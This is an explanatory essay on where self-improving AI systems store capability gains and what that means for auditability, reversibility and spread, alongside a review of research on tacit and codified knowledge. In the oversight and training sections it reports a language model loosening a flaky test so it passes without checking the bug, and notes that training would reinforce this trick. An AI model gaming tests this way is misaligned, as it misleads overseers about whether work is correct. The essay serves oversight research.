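# Where Self-Improving AI Systems Store Their Capability Gains, and What That Means for Oversight

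## What is a self-improving AI system, and where can it keep what it gains?

A self-improving AI system makes lasting changes to itself based on its past work, then keeps working with those changes in place. Most such systems today combine a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, with ordinary software. An improvement can be stored in the model, in the text and software around it, or in a product that leaves the system. Where it is stored affects how well people can supervise the system.

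### The model and what surrounds it

A language model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple processing units that pass signals to one another through connections of varying strength. Engineers call those strengths weights, and training sets them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an algorithm adjusts the connections whenever the network makes a mistake, over billions or trillions of examples. This first stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A second stage, post-training, refines the model, for instance by rewarding good outputs. The final weights are a very long list of numbers that determines how the model responds to any input. A checkpoint is a copy of that list saved at one moment.

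After training, people use the model, a phase called inference, which ordinarily doesn't change the weights. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a survey by Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), therefore describes the model as a stateless inference engine. A new session starts with nothing from earlier ones unless something outside the model has kept a record and feeds it back in.

A model is usually part of a larger system. For example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines models with a chat interface, web access and other components. An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps using tools such as a web browser or a command line. The software that runs the model this way is called the scaffold. Many researchers use "harness" to mean much the same thing.

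*From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes the working cycle. The scaffold combines the instructions, the task and the relevant history into one text and sends it to the model. The model replies with a request, for example to run a program's tests. The scaffold runs them, adds the output to the text and calls the model again. This repeats until the task is over.

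Some of the text in this cycle is used only for the current task. The rest, which consists of standing instructions, stored memories and skill files, is kept for later tasks. A skill file is a written procedure that an agent loads when a task requires it. *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills*, by the Claude developer Anthropic, describes a format in which each skill is a folder containing a main file of guidance and any scripts and reference material. The agent loads the name and description of every skill when it starts up.

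### What counts as self-improvement

Zhou and colleagues speak of self-improvement when a system modifies itself, retains the modification, and uses the revised version for later tasks and further modifications. Ren and colleagues put a similar idea into symbols. At step t, an agent is a pair:

Aₜ = (θₜ, Σₜ)

Here θ stands for the model's weights and Σ for everything they count as scaffold, which they divide into prompts, memory, tools and control logic. Self-improvement is then an update of the pair:

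Aₜ₊₁ = U(A₁:ₜ, E(πₜ; Σₜ, Cₜ))

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. The weights and scaffold together produce the agent's current behaviour, π. The agent works on a set of tasks, C, and can inspect its own scaffold while it works. This work, E, produces a signal, such as a log of failures, a critique or a proposed edit. The update rule, U, takes the signal and commits a new configuration. It also has access to the history of earlier configurations, A₁:ₜ, so it can restore an old one if the new one performs worse.

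An update can change θ, Σ, or both. The system that *SIA* (2026) describes changes both. The paper's shorthand is that the scaffold shapes how an agent searches, while weight updates change what the model knows. This is a useful first approximation, though a file of stored facts also changes what information the system as a whole can use.

The definition has two conditions. First, the signal must come from the system's own work, so an improvement does not count as self-improvement if an engineer thinks of a better instruction and types it in. Second, the change must outlast the task. The system need not carry out every step alone. In weight training, the agent typically generates the examples or scores, and a separate optimisation procedure uses them to update the weights.

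Even an agent that adds one useful line to its own notes meets this definition. Many people mean something much more dramatic. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the phrase "recursive self-improvement" for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and the company said in June 2026 that it had not reached that point. The thesis *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) instead requires a system to improve itself better than its human creators could, and it assumes that new knowledge goes into the weights. The wider definition drops that assumption, which makes it worth asking where gains are stored. Under the wider definition, a capability gain is any lasting increase in what a system can do, wherever the system keeps it.

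### Four places for one lesson

The pair (θ, Σ) needs two changes to be useful for oversight. First, Ren and colleagues' Σ includes both text and code, but a model interprets text and may misread or ignore it, while a computer executes code. So it helps to separate *prompts*, meaning all the lasting text that the model reads when it works, from the *scaffold* in a narrower sense, meaning the software that runs the model. Stored memories count as prompts, and the program that retrieves them is part of the scaffold. Second, some gains are stored in *external artifacts*, which the pair leaves out. These are products that exist apart from the running agent and help build or run other agents.

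An example from software testing shows all four locations. A flaky test is one that passes on one run and fails on the next although the code has not changed. *FlakyGuard* (Li, Behrang and colleagues, 2025) reports that when such a test fails, developers cannot tell a real bug from a false alarm, and that many teams delay a release until they have resolved every failure. One test at Uber sometimes finished before the background task it was supposed to check. The paper's repair system runs a suspect test by itself, 1,000 times by default. If the test never fails alone, the system runs it again together with neighbouring tests, since one of them may be interfering.

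*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, 2026) describes a hypothetical coding agent that works out a procedure like this for itself. The agent is stuck on a flaky test, so it writes a small script to isolate the test and can then check repairs that the random failures had masked. Where might the agent store this lesson?

The system can keep a gain in the model's weights. The developer trains the model on records of sessions in which isolation worked, and the model then tends to isolate suspicious tests even though the procedure isn't written down anywhere in the system.

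Alternatively, the agent writes a skill file, a page of text that lists the signs of flakiness, how many times to rerun and what to compare, perhaps with a short script attached. The weights stay the same, and the lesson has an effect only when the agent opens the file and follows it.

The agent could instead build the lesson into the scaffold as a tool that reruns each failed test in isolation before passing the result to the model. The model then no longer has to read anything about flaky tests.

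Finally, the agent might publish a repaired test library that includes the isolation routine. Any programmer or other agent could then install it. The gain would survive even if the developer deleted the agent that produced it, including its weights, prompts and scaffold.

The lesson is much the same each time. Ren and colleagues make this point about skills in general, writing that an agent can save the same kind of reusable update as a tool, an instruction, a memory entry, control logic or weights, and "the substrate only names where it is stored". But the four versions look very different from outside. The contrast between a trained habit and a written page resembles management researchers' distinction between tacit knowledge, which people show in what they do without stating it, and codified knowledge, which they set down in symbols.

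Gains stored in external artifacts are easy to overlook. Zhou and colleagues put retained resources such as data strategies and experiment configurations in a residual category. As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. Anthropic also gives each new model a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program run faster. Claude Opus 4 sped it up roughly threefold in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview roughly 52-fold in April 2026. This is a test exercise, so it does not measure how much such work speeds up the training of real Claude models. It does illustrate a gain stored in an external artifact, because faster training code changes neither the weights nor the scaffold of the model that wrote it but benefits whoever trains the next one.

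The boundaries between locations are not always clear. A script inside a skill file is code, but it counts as a prompt as long as the model has to read the file and decide to run it. *Knowledge-Centric Self-Improvement* (Wang, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder case. It uses generic agents that each attempt a task, post their findings to a shared forum where other agents support or dispute them, and are then discarded. A final step condenses the surviving claims into bundles for the next generation of agents. A bundle acts as a prompt for the agent that reads it, but the knowledge base exists independently of every agent and works with models from different families. It is reasonable to call the bundle in use a prompt and the portable collection an external artifact, provided an overseer checks both.

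### Effort that leaves nothing behind

A system can also do better on a task without storing anything. Models that reason step by step before answering use more computing power on each question and solve harder problems. The coding agent might spend an hour rerunning its flaky test and reasoning about the pattern before it finds the cause. If the session ends and nothing has recorded the cause, the next session will have to repeat that work. Ren and colleagues use the symbol X for this temporary material, which covers intermediate plans, short-term working memory and the model's internal caches. They leave it out of the agent's configuration because the system typically discards it when the task ends.

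Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues distinguish extra computing at the time of use from two processes that people often group with it. Extra computing searches among results that the existing model and scaffold already allow. Test-time training changes the weights during use. Rewriting the scaffold leaves the weights frozen but may make new results possible. They compare the model to a craftsman's hands and the scaffold to the workshop. A sharper tool lets the same hands do more, but rearranging the workshop doesn't make the hands more dexterous. An auditor who checks only whether the weights have changed will notice test-time training but miss changes to the scaffold.

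Their measurements are mainly about repeated effort. They gave agents four rounds to fix each of 55 real software problems and scored every attempt by the share of tests it passed. With the stronger of two Claude models, the average gain was 0.156 in the second round, 0.068 in the third and 0.029 in the fourth. Repeated effort seems to be reaching a limit, but part of the decline may come from how they measured it, because problems already solved add zeros to the later averages and the remaining problems are harder. They propose an experiment that would settle the matter by holding the model fixed and adding scaffold features one at a time, but they did not run it. Wang and colleagues provide some support from work on prompts, where bundles of lessons from one set of tasks improved results on tasks outside that set without changing any model's weights.

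The isolation script in the original example is hard to classify as either a stored gain or temporary effort. The agent writes it mid-session and can use it in later rounds of that session, but the script may be lost when the session ends. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues concede that they have no principled test for where ordinary reasoning stops and acquiring a tool begins. A rougher test is enough for storage, and the script counts as a stored gain if it still exists and is in use when the next task starts.

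### Three things an overseer needs to know

A self-improving system can store a bad lesson. When Li and colleagues gave a language model the Uber test without the surrounding production code, the model ended the flakiness by loosening the test to let the program skip the step the test was meant to check. An agent that stored this trick would appear to have improved because the test now passed every time, even though it no longer caught the bug.

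*Auditability* is how well an overseer can find a gain, understand it and foresee its effects. An overseer who does not know about a gain will keep relying on tests done before the system changed. One who knows about the gain but cannot read it has to judge it by the system's behaviour, and can observe that behaviour only in situations somebody thought to test. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which came from a meeting of researchers, companies and government bodies, includes auditability among ten principles for managing the risks of agents.

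*Reversibility* is how completely, quickly and easily an overseer can remove a gain. Some changes reveal their harm only after weeks of use, and by then removal may be the main remedy. If removal is slow or partial, the overseer has to be stricter about which changes to allow. *EvoUndo* (2026) points out that a test can show that a modification helps without showing that anyone can remove its lasting effects. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) argues that self-modification is dangerous in conventional designs because it both leaves no faithful record and can't be undone.

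Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, combines them in a score for how hard each layer of an agent is to govern:

g = μc(1 − r) / (o + ε)

The score rises with how fast the layer changes (μ) and how strongly it influences later behaviour (c). It falls as the layer becomes easier to reverse (r) and to observe (o); ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Tallam's values give 0.02 for an agent's written self-description, 0.61 for its memory and 0.90 for its weights. He chose the inputs for illustration and did not measure them, so the ranking of layers is a hypothesis. The formula also covers only a single agent and has no term for copies elsewhere.

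*Spread* is the movement of a gain to other models, agents or organisations. Removing a gain from one system achieves little if a hundred others are already running it. An overseer's authority also tends to cover only one organisation, while files are easily copied to others. In the extreme case, a developer releases a model's weights for anyone to download, and risks then spread "internationally and irreversibly", in the words of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) recommends safeguards in proportion to an update's scope, persistence and potential to propagate. The loosened test would hide bugs in one agent's projects if it were kept in that agent's skill file, but in a popular test library it would hide bugs in the projects of everyone who installed it.

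## What does management research say about tacit and codified knowledge?

Companies also have to keep, understand and transfer what they learn. If a factory finds a better way to dry wood pulp, its owners will want the same result at a plant abroad, ideally before a competitor works out the method. Philosophers, economists and management researchers have studied for decades why this is hard. Much of their work concerns the difference between tacit knowledge and codified, or written-down, knowledge. They disagree about whether these are two kinds of knowledge or two aspects of all knowledge, and about how much of the tacit part people could write down if they tried.

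### Polanyi on skills and readers

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, put the central claim in one line of *The Tacit Dimension* (1966): we can know more than we can tell. People recognise a familiar face among thousands, and most of them can't say which features they went by. In an earlier book, *Personal Knowledge* (1958), he used the example of cycling. A rider who starts to fall to one side steers towards that side, and the curve brings the bicycle upright again. Polanyi worked out the rule. For a given angle of lean, the curvature of the turn has to be inversely proportional to the square of the speed:

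1/r ∝ 1/v²

Here r is the radius of the turn and v is the speed, so a rider going half as fast has to turn four times as sharply. Cyclists follow this rule without having heard of it, and memorising it does not teach a beginner to ride.

Kimble, in *Knowledge management, codification and tacit knowledge*, sets out Polanyi's explanation of why skilled people find their skill so hard to describe. A carpenter driving in a nail attends to the nail, which Polanyi called focal awareness. He is also aware of the hammer, but only as something that guides his hand, which Polanyi called subsidiary awareness. Much of the carpenter's skill lies in how he uses the things he is not attending to, and a description of the nail leaves that out.

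Polanyi applied the same idea to readers. Suppose a traveller writes to a friend about a journey. The traveller makes sense of the experience with what he already knows, then uses his knowledge of writing to compose the letter, and the friend interprets it with different knowledge and experience. In Polanyi's view, words, formulae and maps are "strictly meaningless" without this tacit contribution from a person. Someone who doesn't knit, for example, sees only a string of abbreviations in a knitting pattern.

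This claim is stronger than the familiar one that some skills are hard to put into words. If Polanyi is right, explicit knowledge always relies on tacit knowledge, and a document's usefulness depends on who reads it as well as on what its author managed to write down.

### Nonaka's four conversions

Most managers met the idea through Ikujiro Nonaka, a Japanese management scholar who treated tacit and explicit knowledge as separate categories. He credited the division to Polanyi, but as Kimble points out, Polanyi was writing about knowing as a process that always has a tacit dimension. Nonaka's version had practical appeal because if there are two kinds of knowledge, a company can try to turn one into the other. He named four ways it might do so. His best-known example is the home bread machine that the Japanese firm Matsushita developed in the 1980s, after early prototypes had baked poor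 loaves.

In *socialisation*, one person passes tacit knowledge to another without putting it into words. For example, a software developer at Matsushita trained with the head baker of an Osaka hotel and learned to handle dough by watching and copying him.

*Externalisation* turns tacit knowledge into explicit knowledge. The developer noticed that the baker stretched the dough in a distinctive way, and she described the movement in words the engineers could use.

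*Combination* joins pieces of explicit knowledge. The team combined her description with its other specifications and designed a machine with special ribs inside that reproduced the stretching.

Nonaka uses *internalisation* to mean turning explicit knowledge back into tacit knowledge through practice. For example, an engineer who follows the product manual often enough develops a feel for the work and stops consulting the manual.

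The scheme is a useful vocabulary for describing what happens to knowledge inside a company, but the bread machine is weak evidence that tacit knowledge converts fully into explicit knowledge. The machine's ribs reproduce one movement that an observant apprentice isolated. The rest of the baker's knowledge, such as how to adjust for a humid day or a different flour, may have stayed with him. A follower of Polanyi would add that the engineers understood the phrase about stretching only because they had spent months working with dough.

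### Measuring how tacit something is

Neither Polanyi nor Nonaka gave researchers a way to tell whether one piece of knowledge is more tacit than another. The economist Sidney Winter took a step toward one in his 1987 essay, *Knowledge and Competence as Strategic Assets*. He suggested placing knowledge on several scales: how far its holders can articulate it, whether an outsider could work it out by watching it in use, how complex it is, and whether it works by itself or only as part of a larger system. The same knowledge can rate differently on each scale, as with a card trick that is simple to explain but very hard to work out by watching.

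Kogut and Zander (2003), in *Knowledge of the firm and the evolutionary theory of the multinational corporation*, first published in 1993, turned part of Winter's list into a questionnaire to settle a dispute about why multinational companies exist. Many economists had treated knowledge as a public good, which a firm can pass on at no extra cost but struggles to sell because buyers can easily get it for nothing. On that view, a company opens its own factories abroad because the market for knowledge fails. But David Teece had already estimated in 1977 that technology transfer accounted for between 2% and 59% of total costs in the 27 projects he studied. Kogut and Zander argued that firms are communities whose members share ways of communicating, which makes them better than outsiders at transferring knowledge that is hard to write down. If so, firms should keep the most tacit technologies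 for their own subsidiaries and license the rest.

They started from a list of 100 major Swedish innovations, kept the more recent ones, and found 44 at 20 firms whose engineers could describe their history. They received answers about 35, among them a milk steriliser, an air-cushioned lawn mower and a telephone exchange. Respondents rated statements on these scales:

- *Codifiability* covered how far the firm had put, or could put, its manufacturing knowledge into documents and software. One statement was that a useful manual describing the process could be written.
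- *Teachability* covered how easily new workers picked the process up, for example by talking to skilled colleagues or by studying blueprints.
- *Complexity* added up the importance of four types of manufacturing process, such as shaping a material and assembling parts.

They left out Winter's question about what an outsider can observe, because the answers correlated highly with the other measures.

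The firms had transferred the manufacture of these products abroad 82 times, 41 times to wholly owned subsidiaries and 41 times to joint ventures, licensees and other outside parties. Kogut and Zander fitted a logit model, which relates the odds of an outcome to a weighted sum of possible causes. If p is the probability that a transfer went to a wholly owned subsidiary, their main result is:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a − 0.32 C − 0.21 T + 0.26 X + …

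C stands for codifiability, T for teachability and X for complexity, and a is a constant. The remaining terms, for the age of the technology and the number of earlier transfers, had no significant effect. A technology one standard deviation more codifiable than another, but otherwise the same, had about half the odds of going to a wholly owned subsidiary. An extra standard deviation of teachability had almost the same effect, while an extra standard deviation of complexity nearly doubled the odds.

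Codifiability and teachability, the two measures that sound most alike, had a correlation of only about 0.02. A company could apparently document a process thoroughly and still have trouble teaching it, or teach it easily with hardly any documents. This is evidence against treating "tacitness" as a single quantity.

The evidence has limits. The 82 transfers came from only 35 innovations, and transfers of the same innovation share one set of answers about the manufacturing process. Kogut and Zander also had no detailed data on what the recipients already knew, which on Polanyi's account is half of what matters. When they grouped joint ventures with wholly owned subsidiaries, the results became less significant. They suspected that this was because knowledge in a joint venture differs from knowledge inside one firm, but the grouping also left few outside transfers, which might also explain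 the change.

### Faster inside the firm, but also faster to rivals?

A company that documents its process to help its own foreign plants may also help its competitors. Zander and Kogut (1995), in *Knowledge and the Speed of the Transfer and Imitation of Organizational Capabilities*, tested whether companies have to accept this trade-off. They used the same questionnaire, but looked at how long a firm took to transfer the manufacture of an innovation and how long competitors took to imitate the product.

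For transfer, they found what most people would expect. Knowledge that was easier to codify and teach moved faster.

They identified two other determinants of imitation time. One was how widely competitors already shared knowledge of the manufacturing process, since a rival that runs similar machines needs little documentation to copy it. The other was whether the innovator kept recombining its capabilities to improve the product or the process, so that a competitor that had copied one version then faced a better one. They did not name codifiability as a determinant of imitation time.

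Later writers have nevertheless cited the study for the view that competitors find tacit knowledge harder to copy, or that codified knowledge leaks faster. The finding on transfer doesn't establish that, and the finding on imitation doesn't establish that writing things down is safe. An effect of moderate size could easily fail to show up in a sample of only thirty-five innovations. Zander and Kogut also timed the imitation of *products*. A competitor might bring out a similar lawn mower by taking one apart and designing its own production line, without ever seeing the original firm's documentation.

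In the 1993 results, firms transferred codified technologies to outside parties more often, but they chose to make these transfers and presumably helped with them. Codification made it easier for knowledge to leave the firm when the firm wanted it to. This research gives much less support to the popular view that codification also speeds up copying by rivals without the firm's permission.

### Uncodified or uncodifiable?

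By the late 1990s some economists thought the word "tacit" was being used to cover too much. Robin Cowan, Paul David and Dominique Foray, who wrote what they called a sceptical economist's guide to the term, argued in *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness* (2000) for a more precise account of what keeps knowledge uncodified. Kimble quotes their complaint that the notion "now obscures more than it clarifies".

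Cowan (2001), in *Expert Systems*, restated the argument a year later, giving two reasons why a piece of knowledge may not have been codified. It may be impossible to articulate, or articulating it may cost more than it is worth. A mechanic who can diagnose a rare fault by ear might be able to explain how, given a few weeks and a patient interviewer, but nobody will pay for those weeks if the fault turns up twice a year. The two cases look the same from outside because the firm depends on the mechanic in both. If the fault becomes common, or recording becomes cheap, someone may write down the knowledge that can be articulated, while the knowledge that can't be will stay with the mechanic.

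Codifying knowledge takes more than writing it down. Cowan describes it as requiring a model of the knowledge, a language for expressing the model, and then the messages themselves. Before anyone could write down a tune, for example, musicians had to think of it as a series of separate notes, each with a pitch and a length, and agree on signs for them. After that, recording each further tune took little effort. The first codifiers in a field therefore make most of the investment, which is more worthwhile when many people can read the result. Cowan also warns that codification always creates something new and cannot exactly reproduce the original tacit knowledge. A score leaves out much of what a good player does, and it also lets composers do things they couldn't have done by ear.

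Zollo and Winter take a similar view in *From Organizational Routines to Dynamic Capabilities*. They hold that people in organisations articulate only a small fraction of what they could, and that organisations differ greatly in how much effort they put into doing so. They treat articulation and codification as deliberate investments in learning. A team that has to discuss or write down how it works often discovers which of its actions lead to good results, so the exercise can help even if nobody reads the document afterwards. But it can also reduce the variety of ideas and make an organisation more rigid.

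This explains fairly well why companies leave so much unwritten, but it is harder to test than it looks. Whenever an attempt at codification fails, a defender can reply that more money would have made it succeed. The codifiability scale that Kogut and Zander used cannot settle the matter either, because it combines a statement about whether a useful manual *could* be written with one about whether extensive documentation already *exists*. A low score might mean that the process is hard to describe or only that nobody has described it yet.

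### The codebook and its reader

Cowan and his co-authors also argue that a group's knowledge can seem tacit, as if nobody could write it down, when it has already been written down. The group may have what they call a displaced *codebook*, a body of shared background that everyone learned so long ago that they no longer look at it. A visitor to a laboratory who sees people exchange half-sentences and do intricate things without a manual can miss the codebook that gives the half-sentences their meaning. Cowan gives the example of an economics professor, who uses the contents of introductory textbooks all the time but rarely opens one.

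The distinction matters when a newcomer arrives. If the codebook exists, the newcomer can study at least part of it. If it doesn't, the newcomer has to learn from the people who have the knowledge, and it may be lost when they are gone. Some sociologists have argued that this could happen with the design of nuclear weapons.

Zollo and Winter describe how a codebook might be displaced. A firm works out a new procedure through discussion and writing, then repeats it in many places until it becomes automatic. People get better at the procedure but lose track of why they do each step, until even they have difficulty explaining it. The firm may still have the original document, but the practice has adapted to local conditions and no longer matches it. So knowledge can move from codified to tacit without anyone deciding that it should.

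Kimble recounts Paul Duguid's reply that the codebook does not get rid of tacit knowledge. A message needs a codebook to explain it, but the codebook is itself a message, so it needs explaining too. Either it explains itself, which is circular, or it relies on a second codebook, which relies on a third, and so on without end. In practice, the series stops when someone understands a codebook without needing another. A dictionary, for example, defines every word using other words, so it is useful only to people who already know some of them.

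Kogut and Zander observe that a physics textbook offers the same information to everyone who opens it, but few can interpret it. Among the economists, Cowan concedes that the ability to read a code can be an important form of tacit knowledge, and that a community has to invest in that ability before any code is useful to it.

The two sides therefore disagree less than their tone suggests. Duguid's regress shows that codification has to stop somewhere and leave the rest to the reader. It doesn't show where the stopping point lies, or that any particular skill is impossible to write down. The economists can accept the regress and treat the reader's training as one more cost, which a profession pays once and spreads over thousands of documents. But when they call a document codified knowledge, they have to say for whom, because the same maintenance manual may be complete for an experienced mechanic,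 a rough guide for an apprentice and useless to an accountant.

### Why good practice stays where it is

Even units of the same company, which share an owner and usually a language, often struggle to transfer knowledge to one another. Gabriel Szulanski, who studied such transfers in the 1990s, frequently found that one unit performed twice as well as an otherwise comparable unit, and occasionally ten times as well. *Exploring Internal Stickiness* (Szulanski, 1996) examines what keeps the weaker unit from adopting the better practice. Managers mostly blamed motivation, saying that people guard their turf, that nobody rewards them for sharing, and that recipients dislike anything they did not invent.

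He surveyed eight large companies, including Chevron and Rank Xerox, on 122 transfers of 38 practices, from software development procedures to costing methods. He included only practices that required the coordinated work of many people. For each transfer he sent one questionnaire to the unit that had the practice, one to the receiving unit and one to a third party, and he got 271 back. The questionnaires measured nine possible barriers and "stickiness", meaning how much trouble the transfer had caused. Four parts of the stickiness measure covered problems before the decision to transfer, during implementation, in the first period of use and once the practice had become routine. The fifth covered delays, overspending and disappointment with the outcome.

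Szulanski then used canonical correlation, a method for relating two groups of variables. It looks for the weights that make a weighted sum of one group correlate as strongly as possible with a weighted sum of the other:

R = max corr(a₁S₁ + … + a₅S₅, b₁B₁ + … + b₉B₉)

S stands for the five measures of stickiness and B for the nine barriers. R came out at 0.87, so the two sums shared about 75% of their variance. The weights b show how much each barrier contributed:

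| Barrier | What it means | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient lacks absorptive capacity | The unit cannot recognise the value of new knowledge, take it in and apply it | 0.53 |
| Causal ambiguity | People cannot tell exactly why the practice works | 0.34 |
| Arduous relationship | The two units are distant and communicate with difficulty | 0.33 |
| Recipient lacks motivation | The unit drags its feet or rejects the practice | 0.18 |
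| Barren organisational context | The company's structure and systems hinder transfers | 0.10 |
| Source not seen as reliable | The recipient doubts the other unit's expertise | 0.09 |
| Unproven knowledge | The practice has no record of success | 0.09 |
| Source lacks motivation | The unit is reluctant to share or help | 0.05 |
| Recipient lacks retentive capacity | The unit has trouble keeping a new practice going | −0.25 |

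Absorptive capacity depends largely on what the recipient already knows, a point close to Polanyi's about readers and the economists' about codebooks. Causal ambiguity can remain even when a process is fully documented, because people at a plant can write down every step and still not know which ones matter. The recipient then either copies everything, including incidental details, or changes something that turns out to be essential. Part of the ambiguity comes from tacit skill and part from the new site, where people may not yet understand how local conditions affect the practice.

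The negative weight in the last row means that units that were bad at keeping practices going tended to have less trouble, which is surprising. Szulanski's explanation is that the companies reported on transfers only four to eight months after first use, when a strong ability to retain routines mostly protects the *old* routine, which people have to unlearn.

Szulanski concluded that barriers of knowledge clearly outweigh barriers of motivation. The data support this, with some reservations. Because many respondents had skipped items about outcomes, the main analysis used only 87 of the 271 questionnaires. He repeated it without the outcome measure, which raised the number to 142, and the same three barriers had the largest weights. The smaller weights changed, so their order means little. A more serious problem is that the design is correlational and relies on memory. People who have been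 through a painful transfer may decide afterwards that the recipient wasn't capable. Szulanski also admits that he missed abandoned transfers, and a transfer that somebody sabotaged early on is especially likely to be abandoned. That would make motivation look less important than it is. It's also debatable whether a bad relationship between two units is a barrier of knowledge or of motivation. The result for absorptive capacity, which has by far the largest weight, is the most secure of the three.

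### People, tools, tasks and the links among them

Szulanski deliberately chose practices that no single person could carry out, so the knowledge could not be copied from any one person. Linda Argote and Paul Ingram took up this point in *Knowledge Transfer: A Basis for Competitive Advantage in Firms* (2000), a review of where knowledge resides in organisations. They name people, tools and tasks as the three basic elements. Tools include hardware and software, and tasks include an organisation's work routines. Knowledge also resides in the links among these elements, such as who works well with whom, who is best at which task, and which tool suits which job.

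A company can move knowledge by moving the element that holds it, such as by posting an engineer abroad or shipping a machine, or by changing the elements at the receiving end through training and communication. Argote and Ingram thought the links between elements are the hardest to move, especially those that involve people, because they have to fit what is already at the new site. Suppose a bakery chain opens a new shop and sends it a good oven, the recipes and one of its best bakers. In her old shop, the baker knew that one colleague always let the dough rise too long, and she allowed for it when she set the oven. The colleague knew she would, though neither of them ever mentioned it and it isn't in the recipe. This knowledge doesn't help her in the new shop because she is working with different people.

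Links between tools, or between a tool and a task, are easier to transfer because machines and standard procedures vary less from place to place than people do. Argote and Ingram concluded that a firm that keeps its knowledge in the links among its people can still pass it on internally, with effort, by moving groups and training them together, while a competitor who hires away one employee or buys the same machine gets only a fragment. They based their argument on earlier studies, many of which looked at one element at a time, and did not measure the different links side by side. Their argument does offer an answer to Zander and Kogut's dilemma, which is that a firm can document each part and still be hard to copy because the parts work well only in combination.

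## How does a system store a gain in its weights?

Training stores a gain in a language model's weights, and the model keeps it whether or not anyone writes it down, much as a baker keeps an improved skill at handling dough. In a self-improving system, the model produces much of its own training material.

### The training loop

Suppose a developer wants the coding agent to get better at repairing flaky tests. The model first attempts several hundred repairs. A program scores each attempt, for example by running the repaired test many times. An optimiser, which is ordinary software, then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The new checkpoint replaces the old one and produces the attempts for the next round. Some systems, such as *SIA*, also change the scaffold in the same loop.

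Ren and colleagues write a single step of the optimiser as:

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − ηₖ ∇L(θₖ; Bₖ)

- θₖ is the complete list of weights after k steps.
- Bₖ is a small batch of the training material.
- L, the loss, is a number that measures how badly the model does on that batch, for instance how unlikely it is to produce the good repairs.
- ∇L, the gradient, has one entry for each weight, showing how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Subtracting it moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss.
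- ηₖ is the step size, which keeps each move small.

With a step size of 0.001, a weight of 0.5 whose entry in the gradient is 2 becomes 0.498. One round of the loop contains many such steps.

The score determines which attempts enter the batch or how much each one counts. The optimiser receives no other information about what the developer wants. If an agent makes a test pass by loosening it, and the scoring program checks only that the test passes, training will make the model more likely to loosen tests.

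*Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) counts such a loop as self-improvement as long as it runs without continuing human annotation or correction and each round builds on earlier ones. The definition allows separate models to do the scoring.

### Filtering, reinforcement learning and self-play

The simplest method is to discard the bad attempts and fine-tune the model on the rest, which means continuing its training on a small, specialised set of examples. For code, automatic tests can do the filtering. Without such a check, some methods ask the model the same question many times and keep the most common answer. Ren and colleagues point out that this fails when the model is confidently wrong, because repeated attempts then agree on the same mistake. A model that repeatedly trains on its own output can also learn its own errors and lose variety. One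 safeguard is to add the generated examples to the original training data instead of replacing it.

Filtering makes no use of the failures. Reinforcement learning does, by making successful attempts more likely and unsuccessful ones less likely. In a common version, the model makes a group of attempts at the same task, and the training program compares each score with the group's average. If all the attempts get the same score, the group teaches the model nothing. For tasks scored as pass or fail, Liu, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *Explorer-Zero*, give the probability of this as:

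pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ

Here p is the model's chance of success and G is the number of attempts in each group. With a 5% chance of success and eight attempts, every attempt fails in about two-thirds of the groups, and those groups are wasted. Reinforcement learning therefore needs tasks that the model can solve some of the time.

Self-play generates such tasks automatically. One copy of the model, the proposer, sets tasks, and another, the solver, attempts them. The proposer's reward for difficulty is highest when the solver succeeds half the time. In Explorer-Zero, the proposer carries out each task itself and saves the state of the environment at several points. The solver gets partial credit for reaching those states, so two failed attempts can have different scores.

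Liu and colleagues used self-play to raise the success rate of a 4-billion-weight model from 17% to 85% on ALFWorld, a simulated household, and from 7% to 43% on a set of science tasks. On AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps, self-play raised a 30-billion-weight model's success rate from 25% to 60%. Training on human-written tasks instead raised it to 63%. Human-written tasks had a larger advantage on ALFWorld, where training on them led to a 96% success rate. Self-play followed by training on human-written tasks did better than either method alone in all three environments.

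*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme version that starts from random weights. One model writes small programs while another learns to predict their output. The second model never trains on natural data, yet it gets steadily better at predicting such data with more computing power. The method is an early proof of concept and not yet a way to build a useful model.

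### Training during use

The loop can also run while people are using the model. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, does this with its model Composer in a cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from users' sessions and turns the users' reactions into rewards. It then adjusts all the weights and releases the new checkpoint if tests show no significant regressions. In a comparison with live users, Composer's edits survived in the codebase 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. The gains are modest, but Cursor can repeat the cycle several times a day.

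*Test-Time Self-Play* (Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov et al., 2026) trains a model for one problem at a time. The model gets a hard programming problem and no means of checking its answers. A proposer writes related practice problems, each with its own tests, and a solver trains on them before attempting the original problem. This raised the share of correct answers by 35 percentage points, and most of the improvement came within ten training steps. It hardly helped on problems that the model solved in less than about 10% of attempts before this training.

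Training stores a capability gain only if the system keeps the new weights for later tasks. If it discards them, the training used a lot of compute for a temporary gain.

### SEAL: a model that writes its own study notes

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari et al., 2025) presents SEAL, a method that trains a model to write its own training material. These texts, called "self-edits", contain training examples or instructions for the optimiser.

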